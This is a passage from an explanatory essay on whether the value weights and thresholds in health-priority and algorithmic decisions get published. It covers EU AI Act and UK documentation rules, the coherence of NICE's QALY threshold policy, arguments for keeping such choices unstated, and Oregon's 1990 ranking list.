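These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list, including those two. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

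The documentation goes to regulators and the bodies that check compliance, but the Act does not require the provider to publish it. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain it when they need it for their work. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

The UK puts more emphasis on publication than the EU does. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, government departments publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. In the template, departments explain why they use the tool, which alternatives they considered, and how people can appeal.

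Neither scheme expressly requires a record of the threshold or the welfare weights. The UK template has no field for them, although a department could include them in its description of the tool. The EU wording comes closer, since a strict regulator could decide that "relevance of the different parameters" covers a severity weight of 1.7, though a lenient one might accept a statement that severity raises priority. A developer that trained a classifier for accuracy could truthfully say that it optimises for accuracy, without disclosing how its cut-off weighs false positives against false negatives.

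The Act's parallel list for general-purpose models, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also covers what the model is designed to optimise for. For a language model, this entry would describe its training and wouldn't show how much weight the model gives to a young patient's years of life.

### Unclear values at a body with a public threshold

NICE has had an official threshold since 2004, yet its statements of principle have still left important values unclear. Charlton (2021), in *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles*, compared the statement that NICE published in 2020 with four rules that its committees were using at the time:

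| Rule in use | What the 2020 statement included |
|---|---|
| Standard range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY | Only the £20,000 |
| About £50,000 for treatments that extend life near its end | Nothing |
| £100,000 to £300,000 for some very rare diseases | "A different threshold", with no figure |
| Lower discount rate for some large, long-term benefits | Nothing |

NICE had told people who commented on the draft that the final version would explain the £20,000 to £30,000 range. Procedural matters made up 45% of the statement, up from 15% of its 2008 predecessor.

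NICE did publish these rules in its technical manuals, and it has since replaced the end-of-life rule with severity weights. Charlton objects that a reader would have to assemble the policy from many documents and still not find the reasons for parts of it. For example, NICE had said that drugs for rare conditions generally deserved no special priority, then created a programme that gave some of them a great deal of priority.

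Individual decisions can be even harder to follow. In 2018 a NICE committee recommended pertuzumab for advanced breast cancer under the end-of-life rule, even though patients were expected to live longer than the rule allowed. The drug had no chance of meeting the £30,000 threshold, and its cost per QALY was confidential. A year earlier, a committee had rejected a weight-loss drug at an estimated £23,750 per QALY, because the estimate was uncertain and the number of possible patients was very large. Both committees explained their reasons, but someone who knew only the threshold would have predicted both decisions wrongly.

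A complete record can also contradict itself. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, reviewed 20 NICE policy documents in force at the end of 2021 and found 7 values, 63 principles and 176 more specific standards. Most of the values supported one another, but there were conflicts over cost-effectiveness, priority for particular groups, how to treat uncertainty, and whether innovation is valuable for its own sake. They accept that a consistent policy can still be immoral, but an auditor should still check the entries in a record against each other as well as individually.

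### The case against full explicitness

Some people think that a society is better off leaving such value choices unstated. The classic source for this view is *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt. They separate the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who gets it, and argue that every method of making these decisions violates some value that people hold dear. A market favours the rich, a lottery ignores need, and a committee may have to judge whose life is worth more. Societies therefore tend to switch methods as the faults of each become obvious, or use methods that obscure the choice, such as a jury that gives no reasons. On this view, publishing a price for a life would damage the belief that life is priceless. That belief may make people treat each other better, even if no budget can be set as though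 it were true.

But a hidden price still determines who gets treatment, and the people who lose out can't object to a rule they don't know about. Charlton quotes the philosopher Norman Daniels, whose work shaped NICE's approach: "There must be no secrets where justice is involved". Calabresi and Bobbitt recognised the problem, since they counted honesty among the values that evasion sacrifices. Their argument also fits software less well than juries. A jury decides one case, while a system can apply the same weights to every patient for years, and its supplier may be able to read them even if patients can't.

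Making value choices public can provoke an outcry. In 1990 Oregon drafted a list that ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness for its public insurance programme for poor people, and it placed capping teeth above surgery for appendicitis. After public objections, the state replaced it with a list that relied more on its commissioners' judgment. This partly supports critics of openness, because the outcry led to a list whose values were harder to see. But the first list was bad, and people could object to it only because they had seen it.

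A more practical worry is that companies might price up to a published threshold, or doctors might exaggerate urgency. Secrecy offers limited protection, since a company, like an auditor, can estimate the threshold from enough past decisions. It also favours large companies and experienced hospitals over newcomers. It is usually better to check the inputs or choose ones that are hard to manipulate. The agency has a stronger case for withholding how it detects false entries than for withholding the weights.

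Finally, a published weight of 1.7 can suggest more precision than anyone's moral views have, but the software uses 1.7 whether or not the hospital publishes it. The hospital can publish the defended range next to the figure, along with the number of places that change within that range. It may not need an exact weight to choose between two programmes. A board that can't agree whether to give the worst off a weight of 1.5 or 1.8 can still agree that the weight should be more than 1.25.
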